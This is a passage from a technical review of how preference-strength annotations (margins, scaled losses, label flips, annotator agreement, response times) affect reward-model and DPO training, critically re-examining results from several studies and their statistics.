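Chittepu and colleagues corrupted a different annotation, the label that records which of two preferences is stronger. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and took the original labels from score differences in UltraFeedback. For each label, the loss widens the gap of the stronger preference and uses the gap of the weaker one as the margin.

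The experiments used two methods to choose which preferences to compare. Iterative sampling uses every preference equally often as the stronger of a pair, each time with a weaker partner. Random sampling draws both preferences at random, so strong preferences are more often the stronger of the pair, and training concentrates on them.

They flipped each label with probability 10%, 30% or 50%. The loss of information is not proportional to the flip rate. By Shannon's measure, a label that is wrong 10% of the time carries 53% as much information as a perfect one, a label wrong 30% of the time carries 12%, and a label wrong 50% of the time carries none.

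As flips increased, the correlation between learned gaps and true score differences fell, more steeply for iterative than for random sampling. The win rate against ordinary DPO, as judged by UltraRM, a larger reward model, also fell. But accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs fell only marginally with random sampling and rose slightly with iterative sampling. The correlation can fall while accuracy barely changes because accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the gaps.

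In a second test, labels were flipped mostly when the two preferences were close in strength. The probability of a correct label was σ(Δ/τ), where Δ is the difference in strength and τ sets the amount of noise.

| τ | Chance of a correct label at Δ = 2 | Accuracy, iterative | Accuracy, random | Win rate, iterative | Win rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 80.6% | 67.2% | 56% | 56% |
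| 2 | 73% | 82.2% | 68.4% | 54% | 56% |
| 4 | 62% | 83.4% | 69.3% | 56% | 56% |
| 8 | 56% | 83.3% | 68.3% | 55% | 57% |
| 16 | 53% | 84.3% | 69.5% | 56% | 59% |

Chittepu and colleagues conclude that their method is robust to this kind of noise, but the table has no noise-free row. In their main experiments, random sampling without noise reached 71.1% accuracy and a 62.4% win rate. Even the mildest noise setting scores four points lower in accuracy and six lower in win rate. It would be odd for a little noise to cause this drop when adding much more causes no further damage, so the two sets of runs may differ in some other way.

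At τ = 16, labels are unreliable even for large differences in strength. If Δ comes from scores between 1 and 10, it can't exceed 9, and a label with Δ = 9 is correct only 64% of the time. The last row is therefore close to a test with random labels, and it has the highest accuracy for both kinds of sampling.

### More strength labels for the same pairs

The same method can be used to test overfitting in another way, because a developer can compare each preference with as many others as the budget allows. Chittepu and colleagues created between 1 and 16 strength labels for each of 7,500 preferences.

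| Strength labels per preference | Win rate, iterative | Win rate, random | Accuracy, iterative | Accuracy, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 57% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 68% | 71% | 67% | 66% |
| 4 | 77% | 77% | 65% | 66% |
| 8 | 75% | 77% | 64% | 65% |
| 16 | 69% | 72% | 63% | 66% |

Ordinary DPO was 64% accurate on the same preferences. DPO with the true score differences as margins was 65% accurate and won 60% of comparisons with ordinary DPO. The strength labels therefore seem very valuable at four to eight per preference, where the win rate is 75% to 77%, and somewhat less valuable at 16.

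Their explanation is that the model has too few labels to learn good margins at the low end and overfits to the inferred margins at the high end. The experiment can't confirm this, because more labels also mean more training. With 16 labels per preference, the model goes through 120,000 examples built from the same 7,500 pairs, so it could be overfitting to the responses and direction labels rather than the margins. Part of the rise at the low end may also come from the extra updates.

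Flipping half the labels at each step of this sweep would show whether the peak in win rate comes from the strength labels or the amount of training. The peak would disappear if the strength labels caused it and remain if the amount of training did. Ordinary DPO with 4, 8 and 16 passes would be another useful control. Chittepu and colleagues gave their baselines a second pass on the full dataset, which mostly hurt, but a dataset eight times smaller could benefit from more passes.

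### Gaussian noise on image scores

In an experiment with image generators, performance declined gradually. Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, fine-tuned the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 on groups of up to 30 images per prompt. A reward model called PickScore had scored every image. Their method turns the scores r in a group of N images into weights,

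weight of image i = e^(rᵢ/T) / Σ e^(rⱼ/T) − 1/N

where T is a temperature, set here to 0.05. Images with positive weights become more likely and images with negative weights less likely. A quadratic penalty gives each image a finite target proportional to its weight, so one inflated score can't pull the model without limit.

In one experiment, researchers added Gaussian noise to the training scores and generated five images for each of 1,632 test prompts. They evaluated the images with another reward model, ImageReward.

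| Standard deviation of the noise | Average ImageReward | Average PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.811 | 21.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.764 | 21.87 |
| 1.0 | 0.699 | 21.76 |
| Before fine-tuning | 0.165 | 21.24 |

With the most noise, the model kept 83% of its improvement in ImageReward and 69% in PickScore. The best method trained on pairs scored 0.720 on ImageReward with clean data, slightly above the noisiest run.

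This noise is large enough to corrupt the direction of a preference as well as its strength. If one image truly leads another by 1 point, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 reverses their order 8% of the time, and noise of 1.0 reverses it 24% of the time. The decline is probably gentle because the errors average out over the dataset's roughly 59,000 prompts. Errors that favour a blurred image for one prompt will favour a sharp image for another. The experiment trains a generator, so it can't show how the same noise would affect a reward model's rankings.

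Replacing the clean scores with evenly spaced ranks did more harm than either amount of noise, lowering ImageReward to 0.579. Keeping only the order worked well in the simulations with response times, where ranks could remove differences between annotators. Here there were no such differences, because a single reward model scored every image on the same scale. The result resembles the simulation with equal speeds, where regression did better than ranking.

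The rank-only version may have failed mainly because it rewarded too many runners-up, and not just because it lost information. At a temperature of 0.05, evenly spaced ranks give the best of 30 images only about half the total weight before centring, and its closest competitors get most of the rest. Training only on which image was best, with no information about size or the order of the others, scored 0.780.

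### When noise seems to help

Corrupting strength labels can raise accuracy, which makes it harder to claim that the labels themselves are valuable. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that the noise acts as a regulariser, something that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. They think iterative sampling makes the model overfit to weak preferences, and that wrong labels interrupt this.

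This could happen in principle. When labels for similar pairs contradict one another, no single feature of the responses can account for them all, and the gaps stay smaller. But the idea doesn't fit the accuracy results very well. Iterative sampling has high accuracy because it gets more of the weak preferences right, so noise that made it learn them less well should lower accuracy.

A flip also changes which pair the model trains on, which suggests another explanation. Training widens the gap of the preference labelled stronger, so flipping a label widens the weaker partner's gap instead. Suppose iterative sampling creates two labels per preference and picks each weaker partner at random from all weaker preferences. Without flips, the model trains on every preference twice. A preference stronger than only 10% of the others also serves as the weaker partner about 4.6 times, and one stronger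 than 90% about 0.2 times. With half the labels flipped, the model therefore trains on the weak preference about 3.3 times and the strong one about 1.1 times.

So the noise trains the model more often on pairs with weak preferences, and held-out accuracy weights these pairs the same as clear ones. This could raise accuracy without any regularisation. It could also lower the win rate, if that depends more on clear differences in quality. This explanation is at best partial, because flips also shift training towards weak preferences under random sampling, yet accuracy fell marginally there when the flips were random. A cleaner experiment would corrupt only the margins and hold fixed how often each pair is used in training.

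Repetition may explain why noise did much more damage in the simulations with response times. There, the reward model trained on the same 50 pairs 200 times, with the same shuffled times on every pass, so it could memorise the errors. In the flipping experiments, the model saw each strength label once. The image generator made slightly more than one pass through its prompts. Dataset size differed just as much, so these experiments can't separate the two causes.

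Even where noise regularises, it doesn't justify collecting a noisy annotation, because fewer training passes, a stronger penalty on large weights or softer targets can have the same effect without the extra annotation. The fair baseline is therefore a plain model with well-chosen regularisation. The gain may also be limited to in-distribution data. In one of Kaufmann and colleagues' tests on human preferences, entirely random strength rankings raised in-distribution accuracy a little but lowered the score on RewardBench 2.

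### What artificial noise leaves out

Unlike shuffled times, flipped labels and Gaussian noise, annotators' real errors are often related to what the responses contain. This relationship matters more than the number of errors.

Suppose annotators judge which of two preferences is stronger. Half of all winning responses are long, and length is unrelated to true strength. In half of the comparisons, exactly one of the two winners is long. If annotators always call the preference with the long winner stronger and judge every other comparison correctly, 25% of their labels are wrong. A researcher could match this error rate by flipping 25% of the labels at random.

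In the dataset with random flips, when only one of the two preferences being compared has a long winner, that preference would get the "stronger" label 50% of the time, so length would not predict the label. In the dataset with the shared bias, it would get that label every time, so a reward model could lower its loss by giving long answers higher scores. A model that tolerates 25% random flips may therefore still fail with 25% biased labels.

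The speed factors in the response-time simulation are a systematic error, but they are harmless to a method that groups by annotator because each pair goes to a random annotator, which makes speed unrelated to content. If a slow annotator handled all the medical questions, speed would be confounded with subject, and comparing only within that annotator's work would give little basis for judging how strong preferences about medicine are relative to preferences about other subjects.

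The simulations also make wrong choices unrealistically easy to handle. Simulated annotators make most of their mistakes on close calls, which take them a long time, so ranking by speed puts most labels that favour the wrong answer near the bottom. A real annotator who clicks through the task without reading makes quick mistakes, and the ranking would put these at the top, where they push the reward model hardest towards the wrong answer.

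Researchers could corrupt annotations more realistically while keeping the test controlled. They could raise the strength rating by one grade whenever the longer response wins, leave the pairs and direction labels unchanged, and measure accuracy on new pairs in which the shorter response is better.

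## Strength ratings used as margins and weights on real preference data

Developers usually test human strength ratings by training one reward model with the plain Bradley-Terry loss and another with a margin or weight based on the ratings, then comparing accuracy. They rarely corrupt the ratings on purpose, so these comparisons don't separate the value of the ratings from the effects of the new loss. The best-known comparisons, from 2023 and 2024, use models that are now out of date, but their results still influence which loss developers choose.

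### Margins in Llama 2

Meta's annotators for *Llama 2* wrote a prompt, chose between two responses and rated their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better or unsure". Meta collected about 1.4 million of these comparisons across helpfulness and safety. It trained versions of its helpfulness reward model with no margin, a small margin and a large margin, and measured their accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source.

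| Rating | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy, no margin | Accuracy, small | Accuracy, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | – | – | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

Both margins raised overall accuracy by about half a percentage point. The improvement was greatest on the clearest pairs, where the large margin reduced the error rate from 20.9% to 19.3%. Meta argues that accuracy on these pairs matters most for improving the chatbot.

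Meta also concludes that the large margin makes the model less accurate on similar responses. On near-ties, the model trained with the large margin scored 0.2 points below the one with no margin and 0.7 points below the one with the small margin. Meta held out 1,000 pairs from each batch of annotations and collected 14 batches, so the test set has at most about 14,000 pairs. If half of those were near-ties and two models disagreed on 10% of them, the difference between the models' scores would have a standard error of 0.38 points. The 0.2-point drop could then easily be due to chance, and the 0.7-point drop is borderline. With the same rate of disagreement over all 14,000 pairs, the standard error is 0.27 points, so the overall gain of half a point is borderline too.

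If the drop on near-ties is real, it must come from the margins on other pairs, since both scales give near-ties a margin of zero. As calculated earlier, at a reward gap of 2, a margin of 3 makes the gradient from a pair about six times as large. Margins therefore also give more weight to clear pairs, and the model learns relatively less from close ones. This could explain both the improvement on clear pairs and the drop on near-ties. Meta's comparison has no run with shuffled ratings or with the same margin on every pair, so the cause remains uncertain.

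The margins also split the test-set scores into a high cluster and a low one, and the larger margin made the split sharper. This may be because each response normally appears in only one comparison, so the model can satisfy every margin with just two scores, 3 or more points apart.

Whether the split matters depends on how the developer uses the scores. Up to the fourth version of its chatbot, Meta relied on rejection sampling, which draws several responses to a prompt and trains on the one with the highest score, so only the ranking affects training. Later it added proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses the scores themselves. When the scores form two clusters, moving a response from the low cluster to the high one increases the reward a lot, but improving it within a cluster increases the reward only a little. Meta warns that PPO can be sensitive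 to such changes in the distribution of scores and recommends further work on calibration. Separately, Meta found that its reward models' average scores agreed well with people's quality ratings on a seven-point scale, so the scores seem to carry some information about how good a response is.

### Why Meta dropped the margin

In 2024, Meta removed the margin when it trained the reward model for Llama 3, because the improvement from it shrank as the amount of data grew. This is plausible whether the errors in the ratings were random or systematic. If the errors are random, more direction labels leave less for the ratings to correct, and if they are systematic, a margin of fixed size eventually does harm as the data grows.

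Changes in the data may also have contributed. As Llama 2's responses improved, annotators marked a growing share of pairs as near-ties, which have no margin. For Llama 3, Meta still collected four grades but trained only on pairs in the top two. Those pairs would have margins of 3 and 2 on Llama 2's large scale, so the margin would have varied little between pairs.

The filter uses the strength ratings to give pairs in the top two grades, in effect, a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0, which is a cruder version of the scaled loss. Meta therefore dropped the margin but still weighted pairs by their annotated strength.

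### Three losses on the same pairs

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues compared the plain, margin and scaled losses in 2024 on the same 6,766 training pairs. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, with strengths of 1, 2 and 3 as the margins or weights. For each loss, they trained one version from the ordinary chat model and another from a reward model that they had already trained by regression on helpfulness scores. RewardBench accuracy, in per cent, was:

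| Starting model | Loss | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | Plain | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Chat model | Margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Chat model | Scaled | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Chat model | Regression only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Regression model | Plain | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
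| Regression model | Margin | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Regression model | Scaled | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

When training started from the chat model, the scaled loss beat the plain loss by 1.2 points overall, while the margin loss only tied with the plain one. It lowered accuracy by 1.8 points on hard chat and 3.1 on reasoning but raised it by 4.1 on safety.

The margin may not explain the safety result, because the plain model's 90.5% is an outlier. The other six models scored between 93.2% and 94.6%, including the one that used the plain loss after regression. The plain run from the chat model also had a higher learning rate than the other two. Wang and colleagues kept unsafe content out of the dataset, so the safety score depends on how well the model generalises from harmless prompts.

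Starting from the regression model raised the overall score by 1.2 points with the plain loss, 1.5 with the margin loss and 1.0 with the scaled loss. The plain loss then reached 92.7%, the same as the scaled loss without regression. Helpfulness scores may provide much of the same information as strength ratings, although the regression stage also gives the model more training.

Only the scaled loss improved on the regression model. To test whether the extra stage of training was enough to produce this gain, Wang and colleagues converted the helpfulness scores into pairs and trained on those with the scaled loss. The model scored 92.9%, slightly below its starting score of 93.0%. The direct comparisons therefore seem to have added information that the scores lacked. For example, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

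In the reverse order, a regression that started from the scaled model reached 92.2%, below regression alone. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in scale, because Bradley-Terry training had produced scores from about −35 to 5 and the regression had to fit them to a range of 0 to 4.

Wang and colleagues also trained chatbots directly on the pairs with DPO, using each of the three losses. On AlpacaEval 2, an automatic comparison against another model's answers, the plain, margin and scaled versions scored 40.4, 41.1 and 41.0, each with a standard error of about 1.7. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, they scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with 95% intervals of nearly three points either way. Wang and colleagues call scaled DPO the best of the three, mainly on the basis of MT-bench, which they had also used to choose checkpoints. Scaled DPO scored 0.08 points out of 10 higher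 than the plain version on that benchmark.

### How much a one-point difference can support

The scaled loss's lead of 1.2 points on RewardBench comes from one reported result per loss. The overall score is less precise than an average over all 2,985 items would be, because it weights four category scores equally, and hard chat, where models make the most mistakes per item, has only about 450 items. If two models share half of their mistakes, the difference between their overall scores has a standard error of about 0.6 points.

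By that measure, the lead of 1.2 is about two standard errors. The scaled loss's lead of 1.0 after regression is somewhat less than two, and the margin loss's lead of 0.3 is half a standard error. The two leads for scaling come from the same training pairs and test items, so they are weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

Training also adds variation to the scores. When Wang and colleagues learned that 42 of their prompts shared a seven-word sequence with prompts in RewardBench, they removed their 42 prompts and repeated the best run. The score fell from 93.7% to 93.3%. The overlap may have raised the original score slightly. If it didn't, two almost identical runs can differ by 0.4 points, more than the margin loss gained over the plain loss in either comparison.

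Selection also inflates the scores. For each loss, the researchers tried three learning rates, tested up to four checkpoints from each run and reported the highest RewardBench score. If twelve candidates vary at random with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best one will be about 0.8 points above average. Most of this inflation cancels in comparisons between losses whose scores vary equally, but a loss with more variable scores gains more from selection.

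Repeated runs would remove some of the uncertainty. If scores vary by 0.4 points from run to run, five runs per loss would reduce the contribution of training variation to the standard error of the difference to 0.25 points. Reducing the uncertainty from the test items would still require a larger or different test set.

These results make it fairly likely that the scaled loss helped on this dataset, but they give almost no support to the margin loss. No run used shuffled weights, so we can't tell whether the scaled loss helped because the ratings were informative. Noise in the annotations seemed to matter. When Wang and colleagues put back the disputed pairs that their filter had removed, the best model's score fell from 93.7% to 92.7%, and when they also averaged over every annotation instead of the three closest, it fell to 92.3%. But these changes affected direction labels as well as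 strengths, so we can't attribute the drop to errors in strength alone.

### The scaled loss after 2024

Wang, Zeng and colleagues kept the scaled loss for HelpSteer3-Preference in 2025, citing the 2024 comparison as their reason. In the same paper, they reject RewardBench, the benchmark used in that comparison, as a test of the strongest reward models because the best had passed 95%, leaving little room for improvement. They also describe clues to the correct response that are unrelated to quality. In mathematics items, for instance, the correct response puts its answer in a box, while the incorrect one puts it after a heading. Some hard-chat items use GPT-4's judgements as ground truth, which favours reward models trained on those judgements. The scaled loss had its largest lead over the plain loss, 3.2 points, in the hard-chat category.

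They tested the new models on RM-Bench, where the incorrect response is sometimes longer or more heavily formatted than the correct one. A model trained only on the multilingual part of the dataset scored 82.4%, about ten points above the best result they found for earlier reward models. This suggests that the data helped, but not whether scaling the loss did, because their main comparisons vary the training data and not the loss.

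The results suggest a way scaling could cause trouble. The model trained on the English parts (general, science and code prompts) was much more sensitive to length than the model trained on the multilingual part. It preferred a short correct response to a short incorrect one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the incorrect response was long. For the multilingual model, the rate fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. The model trained on all the data scored 78.5% on RM-Bench, nearly four points below the multilingual model.

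English prompts make up four-fifths of the dataset, so they would dominate under any loss. Their annotators also gave stronger ratings on average, and the scaled loss gives more weight to examples with stronger ratings. If those annotators simply used the top of the scale more readily, the loss gives extra influence to the English data, which produced the more length-sensitive model. Training on the full mixture with the plain loss would show whether the extra weight matters.

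Other recent work hasn't settled on one way to use strength ratings, and no loss consistently performed best in the 2026 comparison by Afsharrad and colleagues.

### Strength ratings from GPT-4

A language model can also supply the margins. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, had GPT-4 rate how much better the preferred response was for part of HH-RLHF, on a four-step scale much like Meta's. They then used these ratings in the margin loss.

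The margins raised the reward model's accuracy from 64.3% to 65.6% on the pairs that GPT-4 had annotated, and from 60.8% to 61.7% on the HH-RLHF test set. The HH-RLHF result is more valuable because people chose the preferred response in each pair, so the improvement can't just be closer agreement with GPT-4.

The different teams' results also point the same way. Adding the margin raised overall accuracy in Llama 2 and in this experiment, and the scaled loss raised it in HelpSteer2-Preference. Without the regression stage, the margin loss in HelpSteer2-Preference neither raised nor lowered the overall score. Several small gains from separate teams and datasets are more convincing than any one of them, although researchers are more likely to publish a new method when it works.

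GPT-4's grades probably carried information that the reward model lacked. Qin and colleagues' baseline scored only two points above a 410-million-parameter Pythia model and 11 points below a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. A stronger reward model might already capture much of that information.

The grades may also have helped by marking pairs where the annotator might have picked the wrong response. If GPT-4's assessment contradicted the annotator's choice, the closest grade was "negligibly better or unsure", because none of the four categories covered a preferred response that was worse. Such a pair would then get a small margin or none, and would count for less in training. This would make the grades useful even if GPT-4 could not judge how much better a correctly chosen response was.

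Qin and colleagues also propose a margin that needs no outside judgement. The margin is the average reward gap in the current batch of training pairs, and it applies to every pair whose gap is below that average. The other pairs keep the plain loss. Suppose the gaps in a batch are −1, 0.5, 1 and 3.5, so the average is 1. The method raises the push on the first pair from 0.73 to 0.88 and on the second from 0.38 to 0.62, and leaves the other two unchanged.

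This is nearly the opposite of a strength rating, because the extra push goes to the pairs that the model separates least clearly and to pairs with wrong direction labels, which tend to have negative gaps. Qin and colleagues still report that the method improves accuracy. If so, a margin can help without any information from an annotator, so a gain over the plain loss does not by itself show that strength ratings were accurate.

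### Margins from an ensemble of reward models

Wang, Zheng and colleagues took their margins from the ten reward models that they had used to look for doubtful labels in HH-RLHF. The margin for each pair is the average of the ten models' reward gaps. They conclude that these adaptive margins significantly improve the reward model. (Their printed formula places the margin outside the logarithm, where it would be a constant with no effect on training. Their description implies the usual margin loss.)

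When the average gap is negative, the margin reduces the reward difference a pair needs to reach a low loss. In the earlier example about studying for a test, the average gap is −5.86, and the margin cuts the initial push towards the annotator's choice from 0.50 to 0.003, so the label has almost no effect on training at that stage. In another pair, where the annotator preferred a refusal to give out a singer's home address, the average gap is 9.16 and the margin raises the initial push almost to 1. Where two responses ask nearly the same question about a running routine, the average gap is 0.003 and the margin changes practically nothing.

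The ten models learned from the same direction labels as the final one, so their margins contain no new human judgement, but they can still make better use of the judgements already collected. The margin for a doubtful label comes partly from similar pairs that other annotators labelled, and averaging ten models reduces random variation caused by the order of the training data. The final model also learns from similar pairs, but the doubtful label pushes it the other way during training.

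One test by Wang, Zheng and colleagues suggests that the treatment of doubtful labels matters more than the size of the margins on clear ones. When they trained on only the tenth of the data with the highest average gaps, where all the margins are large and positive, adaptive margins brought only a minor improvement. They explain that the preference differences in this group are already large. With no doubtful labels to play down, the margins could do little except widen those differences.

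Soft labels, which set the target probability below 1, worked much better on the same group. The researchers think ordinary labels had let the model learn superficial patterns. Soft labels penalise score gaps that grow too wide, while a large positive margin widens them further. The term "smoothing" therefore fits the ensemble's margins only on doubtful pairs, because on clear pairs they sharpen the labels.

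Another weakness of the method is that each of the ten models had trained on the labels it then helped to judge. If the models had partly memorised a wrong label, the average gap for that pair would be too high, and the resulting margin would help preserve the error. A developer could avoid this by dividing the data into parts and taking each pair's margin from models trained only on the other parts.

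A developer could test whether the margins themselves are useful by comparing them with simpler uses of the same ensemble. For example, the developer could remove the pairs with negative averages and train with the plain loss on the rest, or use the average score of the ten already trained models as the reward. If either method did as well as the margins on pairs from a different source, the benefit would come from cleaning or averaging, and the strength margins would be unnecessary.

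## Annotator agreement, response time and ranked preferences compared

The comparisons of the plain, margin and scaled losses all used the same kind of annotation, a strength rating. Finding out which annotation is worth collecting requires varying the annotation while keeping the training method fixed. Kaufmann and colleagues did this on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 annotators and four annotations for each pair. It has three possible signs of preference strength: how far the four annotators agreed, whether each called the preference clear or slight, and how long each took.

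### One ranking method, several signals

The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and repeated each run on 30 random splits of the data. To imitate an ordinary preference dataset, they trained on one randomly chosen label out of the four for each pair. Removing ties and very long responses left about 5,800 training pairs. The in-distribution test used the majority label for each held-out pair.

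Every ranking variant uses the loss from the response-time simulations, which trains on the order of preference strength within a group of comparisons. For response times, each group has two comparisons by the same annotator, with texts of similar length. For stated strength, each group has one clear and one slight preference by the same annotator. Annotators marked "slight" more often, so a third of the comparisons have no partner and use the plain loss instead. For agreement, each group has up to five comparisons by any annotators. A control uses groups of two comparisons in random order.

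In the agreement score, a clear preference counts as 1 and a slight one as 0.5. The score is the total for the more popular response minus the total for the less popular one, divided by four. If three people clearly prefer the full Mont Blanc answer and one slightly prefers the bare one, the score is (3 − 0.5)/4 = 0.625.

Accuracy on MultiPref and the two benchmark scores, in per cent, were:

| Training | MultiPref, held out | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
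|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss, three passes | 70.9 | 78.4 | 52.6 |
| Plain loss, two passes | 74.2 | 77.8 | 51.1 |
| Ranking, random order | 72.2 | 76.3 | 47.7 |
| Ranking, response time | 72.4 | 74.0 | 47.2 |
| Ranking, stated strength | 73.9 | 79.2 | 53.2 |
| Ranking, agreement | 75.4 (half the training data) | 80.0 | 55.6 |

The agreement model scored 3.0 points higher on RewardBench 2 than the plain loss with three passes, a difference of more than four standard errors. The gains were mainly in safety, mathematics and Ties, the only category where the size of the gaps between rewards counts. Grouping also changes which pairs share a training batch, so Kaufmann and colleagues trained a model with the plain loss on the same batches as the agreement model. This added 0.4 points on RewardBench 2 (p = 0.536), so batching probably explains little of the gain.

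Stated strength gained 0.6 points (p = 0.414), with a 95% interval from about −0.9 to 2.1, so it could still add a point or two. The test was also limited, because a scale with two grades can only order comparisons in pairs. Response times did no better than a random order and 5.4 points worse than no strength signal.

### Why the random order matters

On held-out MultiPref pairs, almost all of the apparent benefit of response times comes from the ranking loss, regardless of the order used. The model that used response times scored 1.5 points above the plain model with three passes, and with 30 runs each, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A model that used a random order scored 1.3 points above the same baseline.

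Kaufmann and colleagues describe this as a regularising effect, which could arise from the form of the loss. When two comparisons in a group both have a gap of 3, the plain loss pushes each gap wider with a strength of 0.05. The ranking loss pushes the top-ranked gap wider with a strength of 0.51 and the bottom-ranked gap narrower with a strength of 0.44. Half the gaps therefore can't keep growing unless their partners are already much larger, which makes it harder for the model to become overconfident on every training label.

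Stopping training after two passes worked better, at 74.2%, and needed no extra annotations. Neither response times nor stated preference strength improved in-distribution accuracy over this baseline, but annotator agreement improved it by 1.2 points when each method had half the training data.

In-distribution accuracy favours two passes for the plain baseline model, but a third pass raised its RewardBench 2 average from 51.1 to 52.6, mostly through better results on a category that tests whether a response keeps to the prompt. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the model was learning this transferable skill while also overfitting to other patterns. The gain is small relative to the variation between runs, but a developer who chose the number of passes by RewardBench 2 would probably still continue past two.

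The random order also helps explain the weak result for stated strength. On RewardBench 2, real ratings scored 5.5 points above random ones, so they do contain information. But the random order scored 4.9 points below the plain loss, so the net gain from real ratings was 0.6 points. The 5.5 and 4.9 figures are both somewhat too large, because the random control ranked almost every comparison and stated strength ranked only two-thirds of them.

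### What agreement costs

The agreement model trained on one direction label per pair and a strength signal from all four annotators, while the plain model used only the one label. Part of the 3.0-point gain may therefore come from the three extra opinions on each pair. A developer could also use those opinions with the plain loss, by training on the majority verdict or on the share of votes as a target probability.

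Kaufmann and colleagues report that training with annotator agreement matched the plain loss's final RewardBench 2 score with about 30% fewer pairs. However, labelling 70% of the pairs four times each takes 2.8 times as many annotations as labelling all of them once.

Their results on smaller training sets allow a comparison at roughly equal numbers of annotations. Training with agreement on 30% of the pairs takes 1.2 times as many annotations as training with the plain loss on all of them. The agreement method scored 41.2 on RewardBench 2, against 52.6 for the plain loss, but its 75.0% on held-out MultiPref pairs was slightly above the best plain result. For performance on unfamiliar prompts, new pairs were a much better use of the annotators' time. This comparison leaves out the cost of finding prompts and generating responses, and it changes completely if the repeated labels already exist,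 as they do in any dataset that uses several annotators for quality control.

Agreement has another weakness when the developer keeps only one label. In a three-to-one split, the random draw picks the dissenter's label a quarter of the time. The agreement score in the example is still 0.625, so the ranking loss treats the dissenter's choice of the bare answer as a fairly strong preference. Kaufmann and colleagues tried giving such pairs a negative score, which puts them at the bottom of their group. This slightly raised in-distribution accuracy and slightly lowered the RewardBench 2 score, but they warn against reading much into either change.

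### Asking which preference is stronger

Chittepu and colleagues derive preference strength from judgements about which of two preferences is stronger. This resembles MACBETH, a decision-analysis method that builds a numerical scale from judgements about differences in attractiveness.

With g for the stronger preference's reward gap and m for the weaker one's, the loss is

−log σ(g − m)

This loss has the same form as the margin loss, but its margin is the model's own reward gap for the weaker preference. If the weaker gap is 2 and the stronger gap is 1, the gradient on the stronger gap has size 0.73. If the stronger gap grows to 4 while the weaker gap stays at 2, the gradient falls to 0.12. The weaker preference gets no gradient from this comparison, so the model learns it only from comparisons with a preference that is weaker still.

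Each gap can serve as the margin for another, so the gaps can push each other up. Chittepu and colleagues found that this made training unstable, so they keep m between 0 and 10 and calculate it with a slowly changing copy of the model. If the model ranks the weaker pair wrongly, m is 0 and the loss reduces to the plain one.

Chittepu and colleagues applied the loss to DPO, so the gaps are differences between implicit rewards. Their main experiment used the same 3-billion-parameter model as the label-flipping tests, with about 60,000 preferences from UltraFeedback and two strength comparisons per preference. The strength judgements again came from UltraFeedback's score differences. They call these differences "ground-truth" margins, although language models, not people, gave the scores.

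### Two ways to choose the comparisons

With two comparisons per preference, iterative sampling makes each preference the stronger one twice. Under random sampling, a preference stronger than 90% of the others is the stronger one about 3.6 times on average, and one stronger than only 10% about 0.4 times, so random sampling somewhat resembles the scaled loss.

Iterative sampling would also be harder to do with people, because an annotator would have to compare a preference with others until two turned out to be weaker. If the others are chosen at random, this takes about 20 judgements for a preference stronger than only 10% of the rest, although the developer could reuse some of the rejected comparisons elsewhere.

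The table gives accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs and on RewardBench, then the share of responses that the reward model UltraRM scored higher than those of plain DPO. All figures are percentages averaged over six runs.

| Training | UltraFeedback | RewardBench, overall | RewardBench, reasoning | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2 | 75.5 | 75.9 | – |
| Margin of 1 on every pair | 71.2 | 75.8 | 77.0 | 54.9 |
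| Score differences as margins | 71.9 | 77.5 | 78.1 | 61.3 |
| Score differences as weights | 72.1 | 77.1 | 76.3 | 53.7 |
| Strength comparisons, iterative | 80.0 | 76.7 | 69.8 | 57.8 |
| Strength comparisons, random | 71.1 | 78.9 | 76.4 | 62.4 |

Iterative sampling raised in-distribution accuracy by almost nine points. On RewardBench it gained 12 points in chat and 10 in safety but lost 6 in reasoning and 5 in hard chat, so its overall score rose by little more than a point. Its responses beat those of plain DPO, but less often than random sampling's did. With an 8-billion-parameter model, iterative sampling again had higher in-distribution accuracy than random sampling (82% against 71%) but a lower win rate (56% against 63%).

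Chittepu and colleagues explain the conflict by comparing accuracy on preferences of different strengths. Iterative sampling got more of the weak preferences right and fewer of the strong ones. They base their claim that iterative sampling overfitted to weak preferences, discussed with the generalisation bound, on this pattern.

Accuracy and usefulness can also diverge without overfitting. Suppose half of the test pairs are weak, with a true gap of 1, and half are strong, with a true gap of 4. One model ranks 60% of the weak pairs and 82% of the strong ones correctly, for an average of 71%. Another ranks 85% and 75% correctly, for an average of 80%. If each model picks the response it scores higher, the first model's choice is better than the alternative by 1.38 on average, and the second model's by 1.35. The second model is more accurate overall only because it does better on the weak pairs,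 where the correct choice makes less difference.

The strength judgements may also contribute less to the 80% than it appears from the table. In the label-flipping experiments, iterative sampling did at least as well with nearly random judgements. If those runs are comparable, the large gain in accuracy came mostly from the loss and the choice of pairs. Random rankings on MultiPref had a similar but smaller effect.

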